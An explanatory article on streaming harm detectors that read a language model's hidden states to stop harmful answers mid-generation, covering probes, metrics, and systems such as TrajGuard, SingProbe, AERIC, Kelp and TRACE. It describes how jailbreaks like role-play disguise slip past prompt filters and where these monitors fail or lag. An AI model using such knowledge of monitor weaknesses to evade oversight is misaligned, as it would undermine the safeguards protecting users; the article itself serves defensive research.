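# Streaming detection of harmful content from a language model's hidden states

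## Judging a response while it is being written

A streaming detector is a classifier that scores a language model's answer for harm while the model is still writing it, and can stop the answer partway. The operator of the service decides what counts as harmful, which usually includes instructions for making weapons, malware or drugs. Older safeguards use one filter to check the user's request before the model answers and another to check the answer once it is complete. But chat services show text to the user as the model produces it, so the user can see harmful text before the second filter checks it.

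Many streaming detectors use the numbers that a model computes to produce each word.

### From a token to a probability

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Starting from the prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A detector that runs while the model is writing can use only the prompt and the part of the response written so far, called the prefix.

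A language model processes each token through a stack of layers before choosing the next token. A mid-sized model has a few dozen layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for each token and passes it to the layer above. This list is the token's hidden state at that layer, also called its activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026). A hidden state depends on the token and everything before it, so "window" has a different hidden state after "clean the" than after "force the".

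A probe is a small classifier that learns from a model's hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the logit, a raw score that can take any value. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. With h for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for the bias, the whole detector is

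p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which is the form that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take as their starting point for scoring an exchange at each token.

A toy probe might take a hidden state of three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights (1, 0.4, 1) and a bias of −1. The products are 0.5, −0.4 and 2. Adding them and the bias gives a logit of 1.1, which the sigmoid converts to 0.75. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −2.2 gives 0.10. For one layer of Qwen3-8B, the same kind of probe needs 4,097 learned numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's eight billion.

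According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, high probe accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. Even that conclusion requires enough examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* trained probes on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and points out that a linear classifier with so few examples and so many numbers per example has far more freedom than it needs to separate any two distinct topics.

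### The prompt, the finished response and the prefix

A check on the prompt can miss harm that appears only in the response, although it adds no waiting time for the user and runs before any harm occurs. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. Conversations can also escalate slowly over many turns, and a web page or document that the model consults can carry an instruction the user never typed. A prompt check can also stop harmless responses, because the model may answer a harmful request with a refusal or a sober explanation of the danger.

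Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses, for *From Judgment to Interference*. It gives some idea of how often a prompt and its response differ in harmfulness. Of its 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, 6,091 are benign, about a third. A filter that blocked every harmful prompt would have blocked those responses too. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses came from prompts without harmful intent. These figures reflect how the researchers collected the data, not ordinary traffic. The 160 also understates how many harmful responses a prompt filter would let through, because the prompts are labeled by intent, which a well-disguised prompt hides from the filter.

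Judging the finished response, which Li and colleagues call full detection, lets the classifier read the whole text before it decides. But if the service shows the text as it is generated, the user has already read the harmful part by the time the classifier flags it, so withdrawing the message comes too late. If the service instead holds the text back until it has been checked, the user has to wait. At 20 tokens a second, a 160-token answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen for eight seconds.

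Partial detection judges prefixes of a response while the model is still writing it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both full and partial detection by a schedule, the list of token positions at which a guard makes a judgement. For a response of T tokens, full detection has the schedule (T), and a token-level detector has (1, 2, …, T). SentGuard's own schedule consists of the positions where sentences end. At each scheduled position, the guard estimates the probability that the prefix is unsafe, given the prompt, and compares it with a threshold. In the strictest version, which *FreoStream* (2026) uses to define a stream guardrail, a single token judged unsafe ends the generation.

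A detector that judges a partial response cannot see how the response will end. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the response here will cut off chemistry lessons, but waiting for certainty will let through part of a harmful procedure. *FreoStream* attributes two common errors to this missing context, which are refusing sensitive but harmless material and missing harmful content drawn out by a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards). The detector also cannot correct a wrong stop, because the model never writes the sentence that would have shown the answer to be harmless.

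### Whose hidden states

An intrinsic monitor detects harmful content using the hidden states of the model that is writing the answer. That model already computes them to choose each next token, so the monitor adds only a small classifier. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, uses "intrinsic" in this sense and describes such a monitor. An external guard is a separate language model that takes in the conversation as text and computes its own hidden states, though the final calculation is the same as in an intrinsic monitor. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, is a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a linear classifier that gives a probability for every token of another model's response.

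External guards and intrinsic monitors differ greatly in practice, though. An external guard can watch any model whose text it receives, including one that the guard's owner can reach only through a paid interface. An intrinsic monitor needs access to the writing model's hidden states, and because these differ between models, it must be trained anew for each one; Ant Group released separate versions for 29 base models. However, an intrinsic monitor avoids running a second large model. The monitor that *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches to Qwen3-8B has about 16 million trainable parameters, while the separate guards it is compared with have between 4 and 12 billion.

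The literature does not always distinguish detectors that reuse the monitored model's hidden states from external guards. *Kelp* (2025) puts Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor in the first group, but it is an external guard because they made it by retraining every parameter of a Qwen2.5 model.

### One response, twelve tokens

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked house, and the model answers, "Burglary is a crime. Still, force the back window open." Without the final full stop, the answer has twelve tokens (ten words and two punctuation marks). The scores below are invented.

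| Position | Token | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burglary | 0.35 | safe |
| 2 | is | 0.20 | safe |
| 3 | a | 0.15 | safe |
| 4 | crime | 0.55 | safe |
| 5 | . | 0.10 | safe |
| 6 | Still | 0.40 | safe |
| 7 | , | 0.45 | safe |
| 8 | force | 0.42 | unsafe |
| 9 | the | 0.60 | unsafe |
| 10 | back | 0.75 | unsafe |
| 11 | window | 0.90 | unsafe |
| 12 | open | 0.85 | unsafe |

The onset is the token at which the response becomes harmful, here "force" at position 8. A prefix is unsafe if it includes the onset and safe otherwise.

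The detector can stop the answer at the first token whose score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, that token is "back", at position 10. The detection delay is two tokens, and the user has seen at most "force the back" of the harmful text. A threshold of 0.50 causes a premature stop at "crime", four tokens before the onset, while the text still expresses disapproval of burglary. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector never stops the answer, and the user sees all of it.

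Standard classifier measures apply to individual tokens if the detector is scored on the complete answer, ignoring the point where it would have stopped generation. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unsafe tokens that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe tokens that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum.

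| Threshold | Stops at | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "crime" (premature) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 7 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | "back" (delay of 2) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | never | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The threshold with the highest F1 cuts the answer off in the wrong place, because a single false positive barely lowers a score computed over tokens but ends the response in a live service.

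T-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe token scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Five unsafe and seven safe tokens make 35 pairs. The unsafe token "force" scores below two safe tokens, "crime" and the comma. The other 33 pairs are in the right order, so T-AUC is 33/35, or 0.94.

These numbers depend on where the annotator puts the onset. For its own benchmark, Ant Group had a language model label growing prefixes sentence by sentence, and recorded the onset as the start of the sentence that first made the prefix unsafe. Under that rule, the onset in the example moves back to "Still". The delay at a threshold of 0.70 rises from two tokens to four, and T-AUC drops to 0.91, even though the detector is unchanged.

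R-AUC compares the scores of whole responses, so it needs more than one. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives each response the highest score of any of its tokens, which is 0.90 for the burglary answer. Suppose a second harmful answer peaks at 0.65 and two harmless ones peak at 0.30 and 0.72. The harmful answer scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so R-AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector catches both harmful answers and wrongly stops one of the harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0.5. The burglary answer counts as a success even though the alarm came at "crime".

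A detector can therefore classify whole responses well but time its flags badly. In Ant Group's comparison, a detector trained with Kelp's method had the highest average R-AUC, 0.991, but its average T-AUC was 0.919, against 0.948 for the lab's own method on the same base model. For a related reason, Wei and colleagues report two F1 scores. Response F1 uses the prediction at the last token. Streaming F1 counts a response as flagged if the detector judged any prefix it checked to be unsafe, which is closer to what a user would experience.

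A streaming detector also has more chances to raise a false alarm, because it judges the response repeatedly as it is written. If a detector wrongly flagged one safe token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 15 per cent of harmless 160-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but even a low error rate per token can make a detector unusable.

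### The training-inference gap

The obvious way to build a streaming detector is to take a classifier that already works on complete responses and run it on each prefix. Li and colleagues note that some open-source tools do this. They call the problem with it the training-inference gap, meaning that the classifier was trained only on complete texts but receives fragments at run time.

They used FineHarm to measure how much performance drops when classifiers trained on complete responses judge partial ones. They fine-tuned four classifiers on complete responses, one built on ModernBERT and three on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They then tested each classifier on the complete response and on every prefix, where it flagged the response after a set number of unsafe verdicts. They chose that number, between one and ten, on separate validation data. They measured performance with macro F1,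 the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for benign ones.

| Classifier | Macro F1, complete | Macro F1, prefixes | Benign responses wrongly flagged, complete | Benign responses wrongly flagged, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4B) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

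The largest model did worst. It caught 98.4 per cent of harmful responses from prefixes, compared with 92.3 per cent from complete texts, but it also flagged more than a third of benign responses.

Unfamiliar fragments probably don't explain all of the extra false alarms. Benign responses in FineHarm average over 200 words, so each one passes through the classifier hundreds of times, and some extra alarms would occur even if every judgement were as reliable as before. Wei and colleagues' results help to separate the two effects. They adapted several guards to the same training data and had each check the response every ten tokens, so all had the same opportunities for error. On one benchmark of responses to WildGuard prompts, two guards made for complete responses scored lower on Streaming F1 than on Response F1: Llama-Guard-4-12B fell from 84.2 to 74.3, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B from 85.9 to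 79.0. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which its developers trained to judge token by token, fell only from 84.6 to 80.8. The two Qwen3Guard models differ in design as well as training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that training on fragments removes part of the loss and that repeated checking accounts for some of what remains.

A detector trained only on complete responses can also be slow to flag harm. Yu and colleagues trained their detector once on complete responses alone and once with partial responses added. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the version without partial responses caught 53.9 per cent of harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, and its first alarm came on average at sentence 8.9. With partial responses added, those figures were 83.5 per cent and sentence 2.6. The comparison gives no false-positive rate for the version trained on complete responses, so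 some of the gain may come from the other version flagging responses more readily, whether or not they are harmful. Yu and colleagues argue against this explanation because the advantage persists at later sentences. After four sentences, the version trained with partial responses had caught 92.6 per cent of the harmful answers, compared with 70.8 per cent for the version without them.

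## What a model's hidden states reveal as it answers

A streaming detector can work only if the hidden states of harmful answers differ from those of harmless ones. It can stop an answer before the user sees anything harmful only if that difference appears before the harmful text does. Some advance signal is plausible, because the model computes the probabilities for each next token from its hidden states, so they must contain information about what is likely to follow. But services usually pick tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to a harmful ending in one run and a harmless one in another, and a hidden state can at best indicate how likely a harmful ending is.

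### How jailbroken answers drift

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of jailbreak prompts with those of the answers they drew out. They first mapped a benign region and a harmful region, using 8,000 harmless instructions and 10,000 malicious ones. They took the hidden states of the instructions' tokens at selected layers, compressed each state to 64 numbers, and computed each group's average and spread. They left harmful answers out of the map because many models refuse malicious instructions, so such answers are often missing or cut short.

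They then measured how far a new state lies from each group's average, in units of that group's spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance. With z for the compressed state, μ for the group's average and Σ for its covariance matrix, which records the spread in every direction, the distance is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The risk score r is the distance to the benign average minus the distance to the malicious one, with each distance measured in that group's standard deviations. Suppose a state were a single number, with benign states averaging 0 (standard deviation 1) and malicious states averaging 6 (standard deviation 2). A state of 1 is 1 standard deviation from the benign average and 2.5 from the malicious one, so r is −1.5. For a state of 3, the distances are 3 and 1.5, so r is 1.5.

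At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for jailbreaks often fell inside the benign region. They were slightly closer to the states for malicious instructions but still overlapped with those for ordinary prompts. As the model wrote its answer, the states moved into the harmful region. This took more than 37 tokens on average for Llama-2-7B but happened almost immediately for Vicuna-7B. By contrast, when a model answered a question about Chinese emperors, its score fluctuated but never reached the alarm threshold.

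The states drift during a jailbroken answer, but Liu and colleagues did not mark where each answer became harmful, so the states may have moved only as the harmful text appeared. Their method may also understate what the prompt states contain, because distance from an average is a crude classifier. A trained probe might better separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones.

### Turning the drift into an alarm

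Liu and colleagues built a detector called TrajGuard on this drift, and it reads the hidden states of eight layers. They chose the layers where a small random change to a jailbreak's state was enough to move it out of the harmful region. They take this as a sign that a layer is sensitive to safety.

At each new token, TrajGuard averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and computes r at every chosen layer. Within each layer, it takes the mean of the last eight values of r, leaving out the extremes. It then averages across the layers to get a single number, r̄, and blends this into a running score that starts at 0:

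p(t) = 0.2 · r̄(t) + 0.8 · p(t − 1).

The alarm goes off when the running score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on harmless validation data. If the threshold were 1 and r̄ jumped from 0 to 2 and stayed there, the running score would be 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18 over the first four tokens. It would cross the threshold at the fourth token and trigger the alarm at the sixth.

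Liu and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't train a classifier. It still needs 18,000 labeled instructions and a set of jailbreaks for choosing the layers.

An alarm pauses the answer, and the same model gets a new prompt to judge the user's request and the partial answer. The answer ends if the model returns "unsafe"; if it returns "safe", the running score resets to 0 and the answer continues.

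To test the system, Liu and colleagues applied 12 jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer a harmfulness score of 5. The table shows the average success rate across the 12 methods.

| Model | No safeguard | Llama Guard 3 on the prompt | Qwen3Guard on the prompt | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
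| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues summarize this as a 95 per cent defense rate, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway, which make up almost half of the attacks on Llama-2-7B. Qwen3Guard, one of the two guards in the table that checked only the prompt, came close to TrajGuard and did slightly better on Mistral-7B. A good text classifier could therefore detect much of the harmful intent from the prompts alone. TrajGuard's advantage was larger for attacks that hide the request well. DeepInception, which hides the request in role-play, succeeded 31 to 35 per cent of the time against Qwen3Guard and 6 to 19 per cent against TrajGuard. TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for DeepInception.

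These results come from the running score and the judge together. Without the judge, the false positive rate on harmless questions rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. The judge can only cancel alarms, so the running score alone would stop at least as many attacks. When Liu and colleagues used a specially trained Qwen3Guard as the judge in another test, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 16 per cent to zero. The running score must therefore have raised alarms on those answers, and the original judge must have cancelled them. This means the hidden states flag nearly all of the harmful answers in this test, but they also flag many harmless ones.

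### Warning before the harmful text

In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's researchers tested whether hidden states give advance warning of unsafe answers. They used SingProbe, the lab's intrinsic monitor, which computes a response-harm score with a small attention-based classifier, here attached to Ling-3.0-flash. They collected 500 pairs, each consisting of a query and the opening of an answer. Of these, 350 came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones, but every opening was labeled safe. They recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening, then had Ling-3.0-flash write eight continuations of it. A separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, judged whether each completed answer was safe.

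The guard judged 12 per cent of the continuations unsafe. When the researchers grouped the pairs by SingProbe's score, the unsafe share rose from about 2 per cent in the lowest group to 8, 14, 16, 20 and then 43 per cent in the highest. SingProbe gave its scores before the model wrote any of the continuations, so if the openings were correctly labeled, it was not reacting to harmful text.

The result depends on the guard's judgements, which Ant Group's researchers acknowledge may be wrong. In their benchmark tests, the guard had an average F1 of 0.85 on responses. If the guard and SingProbe tend to mistake the same sensitive but harmless answers for harmful ones, the forecast will look more accurate than it is.

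Even in the highest group, 57 per cent of the continuations were safe. A service that stopped every answer at that point would cut off more harmless answers than harmful ones. It could still use the score to choose which answers to watch more closely.

*AERIC* (2026) also aims at advance warning, but for harm that the wording does not make obvious. A polite and sympathetic answer can still encourage self-harm or give dangerous medical advice. AERIC reads one layer of the writing model, the eighth from the end, and computes three linear scores:

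- The hazard score should be high when harmful text is due to begin within the next 16 tokens.
- The support score should be high when an answer is safe, supportive or calming.
- The residual score uses the difference between the current hidden state and a summary of the prompt's hidden states. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with a penalty unless the unsafe answer scores at least 1 higher than the safe one.

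AERIC adds the hazard score and a multiple of the residual score, subtracts a multiple of the support score, and smooths the result with a running average. The hazard score was trained on FineHarm, where the harm is explicit, but the tests used two datasets of implicit harm: DiaSafety, with 1,094 dialogue responses, and Harmful Advice, with 550 examples. The table gives the R-AUC for AERIC on Qwen3-8B, with AERIC's parts added one at a time, and for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, an external streaming guard.

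| Detector | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three scores | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |

The hidden states therefore carry some signal of implicit harm, although 0.714 is far below the values above 0.95 that detectors reach on explicit harm. The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. The hazard score, which is designed to anticipate harm, does no better than the external guard on DiaSafety and much worse on Harmful Advice. The largest gain comes from the support score, which helps the detector avoid flagging safe answers that sound alarming. These tests used the smoothed score at the end of each response, so they measure how well AERIC recognizes implicit harm, not how early.

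### Where in the network the signal sits

A detector's designer also has to choose which layers to read. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B, using the average hidden state over all tokens of a text. On seven safety benchmarks that include both prompts and responses, the middle layers did best, with a macro F1 of about 79. Their explanation is that early layers represent words and grammar, middle layers represent meanings such as malicious intent, and the last layers prepare the choice of the next token.

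The SIREN detector combines hidden states from multiple layers. At each layer, it keeps the hidden-state values that a linear probe weighted most heavily and scales them by how well that probe did on validation data. It then passes the scaled values from all the layers to a small neural network. SIREN scored 86.7 on Qwen3-4B, about 8 points above the best single-layer probe. Some of that gain may come from the neural network, which can learn patterns that a linear probe cannot.

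The signal is concentrated in a small fraction of the numbers in the hidden states. On Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN scored 84.0 using 571 of the 32,706 numbers across all layers, compared with 85.7 using all of them.

Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on growing prefixes of harmful reasoning traces, the reasoning that some models write out before an answer. It caught more of them than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, both at the end of the annotated unsafe passage and up to 256 tokens later. Three reasoning models wrote the traces, but the hidden states came from small Qwen3 models, so a harm signal also appears when a model reads a text it didn't write. The test starts at the end of the unsafe passage, so it doesn't show whether SIREN can give advance warning.

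Two experiments that varied the number of layers had different results. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and every probe that used fewer layers did worse.

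Ant Group's researchers tested SingProbe with input from one to eight layers and found little difference. On complete responses, the R-AUC was 0.9648 with the last layer alone and 0.9677 with three layers, and it never exceeded 0.9684. On streaming benchmarks, it rose from 0.9767 with one layer to 0.9823 with three. They chose three layers because more would make the detector larger and slower for little gain. The extra layers helped more in detecting hallucinations, or made-up facts, where the AUC rose from 0.7750 with one layer to 0.7963 with three.

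Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, while Cunningham and colleagues measured missed attacks at one very strict threshold, where detectors with almost the same AUC can miss very different numbers of attacks. Suppose a detector scores 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers, and only one false alarm (0.1 per cent) is allowed. If two harmless answers score higher than 50 of the harmful ones, and the ranking is otherwise perfect, the threshold has to be above those 50 to avoid a second false alarm. The detector then misses half of the harmful answers, although its AUC is 0.999. If only one harmless answer scored that high, the detector would catch every harmful answer, and its AUC would be 0.9995.

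The classifiers also differ. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is linear, so it can only add up evidence that is already in a simple form in each layer. SingProbe's attention-based classifier can combine the numbers within a layer in more complicated ways, so it may need fewer layers. SIREN's results fit this explanation only loosely, because its classifier is also nonlinear and SIREN was not tested with fewer layers.

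The test data may also contribute to the gap. People trying to get past a safeguard wrote the attacks on Claude, and a disguise that hides harm at one layer may leave traces at another. SingProbe's benchmarks contain more ordinary harmful responses. The two models also differ in ways that could affect how they spread information across layers. The most useful missing figure is SingProbe's rate of missed harmful responses at a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, for each number of layers. It would show whether the choice of measure accounts for most of the gap.

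### Does the score reflect the request or the answer?

Because hidden states also depend on the prompt, a detector could do well on many benchmarks by recognizing harmful requests and ignoring what the model writes in reply. It would raise alarms early, but with the same false positives as a prompt filter.

The intent of a query can still be read from the model's hidden states while it answers. SingProbe scores this intent separately, and Ant Group's researchers tested those scores by averaging them over the tokens of the response. The average F1 for classifying queries was 0.867, close to that of the best external guards.

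Some of the early alarms look like reactions to the request. In a further test of *AERIC*, Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench after being instructed not to refuse. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64 per cent of them, and about nine-tenths of those alarms came within the first eight tokens, which are often just an introductory phrase. The test didn't check whether the answers were harmful, so it is unclear whether AERIC was predicting harmful answers or recognising harmful requests.

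The same doubt applies to TrajGuard's map, because it contains only instructions. A state close to the harmful region resembles the model's state while reading a malicious request. The running score also responds partly to a query's subject. On Vicuna-7B, it triggered the judge 0.06 times per query on ordinary instructions, but 0.47 times on XSTest, a set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

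Jiao and colleagues also note that a model's early reasoning may repeat the user's sensitive request, so they suggest a more lenient threshold during that phase.

Still, recognizing the request can't explain all of the results. FineHarm allows a rough check because it contains many safe answers to harmful prompts. A detector that identified harmful prompts perfectly but ignored the answers would have an R-AUC of about 0.81 on the full dataset. SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash reached 0.996 on the benchmark. SingProbe's training data paired harmful prompts with both refusals and harmful answers, which discouraged it from relying on the prompt.

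A similar calculation applies to the forecasting test. If every unsafe continuation came from the 350 pairs drawn from unsafe examples, the unsafe share among those pairs would be 17 per cent. A score that only separated the two kinds of pair could not exceed that share, but SingProbe's highest group reached 43 per cent, so its score must also distinguish among the pairs from unsafe examples. It might do so by recognizing which requests the model is most likely to comply with, so even this result does not isolate the contribution of the answer.

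Comparing different answers to the same request gives better evidence. AERIC's residual score was trained on such comparisons, and adding it raised R-AUC by about 0.015 on both datasets. Ant Group's researchers also generated many continuations from each of 16 pairs of a query and the opening of an answer. Dropping the continuations that SingProbe scored highest lowered the share that turned out unsafe. All the pairs started with a similar mix of safe and unsafe continuations, so differences between requests should have mattered much less. However, SingProbe scored each continuation after 64 new tokens, some of which may already have been harmful.

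In TrajGuard's experiments, the score climbs while the request stays the same, which also suggests that the answer matters. But Liu and colleagues explain their results on encrypted requests by saying that the model has to decipher such a request to answer it, which brings the harmful meaning into its hidden states. If so, the rising score could reflect the model's growing understanding of the request. The experiments used answers to harmless instructions as the comparison. Disguised requests that the model understood and then refused would have been a better control.

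A detector might also combine the two signals and flag any answer where the request is harmful and the model has not refused. That would explain high scores on harmful answers, low scores on refusals, and much of SingProbe's ability to forecast. But the detector would wrongly flag answers that engage with a dangerous request and give only safe information. SingStreamBench, Ant Group's streaming benchmark, can expose this error because it includes safe openings with safe continuations.

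## Detectors that score each token

Token-level detectors differ mainly in which layers they read and in what they carry over from one token to the next. A detector that reads only the current token's hidden state can still react to earlier text, such as an instruction three sentences back, if that state still represents it. Keeping a separate memory may help when the current state no longer represents the earlier text clearly, or when the evidence is weak at each token but builds up over many.

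### A linear probe over all layers

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues attach to Claude has no such memory. At each token, it joins the hidden states of all L layers end to end into one long list and scores that list as a single-layer probe scores one hidden state. The logit is therefore a sum of one contribution per layer plus the bias:

logit = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + b.

Suppose a model has two layers. The first contributes 1.5 to the logit, the second contributes −2, and the bias is −0.5. The logit is then −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.27. Each layer's contribution is independent of what the other layers contain, so the probe can't learn a rule such as "count the first layer's signal only if the second layer's signal is also present".

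Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The probe for this model has 188,416 weights and a bias. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so scoring a token takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations. By the same count, a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The estimate for the guard leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text, so the real gap is wider.

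Between tokens, the probe stores a single number, a running average of its logits.

At the same refusal rate, the simple probe let through fewer attempts to obtain weapons information than a separate guard about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as few as a guard built from Haiku 4.5 itself. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Its success also depended on the training method, since a probe with the same inputs but ordinary training let through more attacks.

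A detector can also be more complex without having a memory. ShieldHead passes the last layer's hidden state through a three-layer neural network, which can combine the state's values in ways that a linear probe cannot. According to *Kelp*, that network has 92 million parameters, several times as many as Kelp's own detector, which does have a memory.

### Kelp's gated memory

*Kelp* argues for memory on the grounds that a single hidden state serves mainly to choose the next token, so it may mostly reflect the current wording or a reassuring closing remark. A detector that reads only the final state could also miss harmful content that appears briefly in the middle of an answer.

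Kelp reads one layer. It first compresses each hidden state into a shorter list, x, which has 1,024 numbers in the version that Wei and colleagues trained for comparison. Its memory, s, is a list of the same length. At each token, Kelp computes two lists of gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

- The update gate, z = σ(xW_z + sU_z + b_z), determines how much of the memory to replace.
- The reset gate, k = σ(xW_k + sU_k + b_k), determines how much of the old memory to use in forming its replacement.

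The W and U matrices and the b lists are learned. With ⊙ for multiplying two lists number by number, the proposed replacement is

c = tanh(xW_h + (k ⊙ s)U_h + b_h),

where tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Kelp then mixes the old memory with the replacement:

s′ = (1 − z) ⊙ s + z ⊙ c.

Suppose one number in the memory is 0.2 and its proposed replacement is 0.9. An update gate of 0.1 changes the number to 0.27, while a gate of 0.8 changes it to 0.76. A strong sign of harm can therefore change the memory substantially within one token, while a weak one leaves it mostly unchanged.

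A further step is meant to anticipate rising risk by adding a fraction of the latest change, s′ − s, to s′. At run time, Kelp adds only 1/2,048 of that change. When the memory number jumps from 0.2 to 0.76, the step adds about 0.0003, which is too small to give much warning. Any ability to anticipate harm therefore has to come from the hidden states and the gates. Without this step, the equations are those of a gated recurrent unit, a standard kind of recurrent network. A linear classifier turns the updated memory into a harm score.

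Before the answer begins, Kelp also converts a weighted average of the prompt's compressed hidden states into the starting memory. A prompt of 32,000 tokens therefore needs only one summary, and the memory stays the same size however long the answer becomes.

The detector has about 20 million parameters. Its memory holds 1,024 numbers, so the six square matrices for the gates and the replacement account for about 6.3 million of those parameters.

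### SingProbe's attention block

SingProbe joins the hidden states of three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model. It uses attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens, instead of a gated memory.

For each token, an attention block computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the available tokens and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The output, O, is the weighted average of the values. For example, if the comparisons with three tokens give 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 0.73, most of which comes from the first token's value.

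SingProbe adds the output, O, to the query, Q, and normalizes the sum, giving Norm(Q + O). A linear classifier converts the result into ten scores: eight for the intent of the user's request, one for the harmfulness of the response and one for hallucination.

*SingProbe Technical Report* calls this a temporal head, which implies that the attention covers earlier tokens as well as the current one. If so, the detector's memory would hold the keys and values of all those tokens and grow with the length of the answer. But SingProbe could then look up any earlier token directly, whereas Kelp can use only what remains in its fixed-size memory.

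### TRACE's recurrent network over concepts

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a gated recurrent unit, but gives it an extra input that a person can inspect. It learns a codebook of 800 vectors, each standing for a pattern, or "concept", that recurs in a model's hidden states. At each token, TRACE blends the hidden state from one layer with a learned transformation of it, then finds the codebook vector nearest to the result.

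Each concept has a harmfulness score based on the training responses in which it appears. If N responses contain the concept, H of them are harmful, and r is the harmful share of all training responses, TRACE first computes

q = (H + 10r) / (N + 10).

The added tens pull q towards the overall harmful share, r, most strongly for rare concepts. The harmfulness score is (q − r)/(1 − r) if q is at least r, and (q − r)/r otherwise, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 30 per cent of all responses are harmful. A concept found in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, scores 0.51. A concept found in two responses, both harmful, scores 0.17, because two examples are weak evidence.

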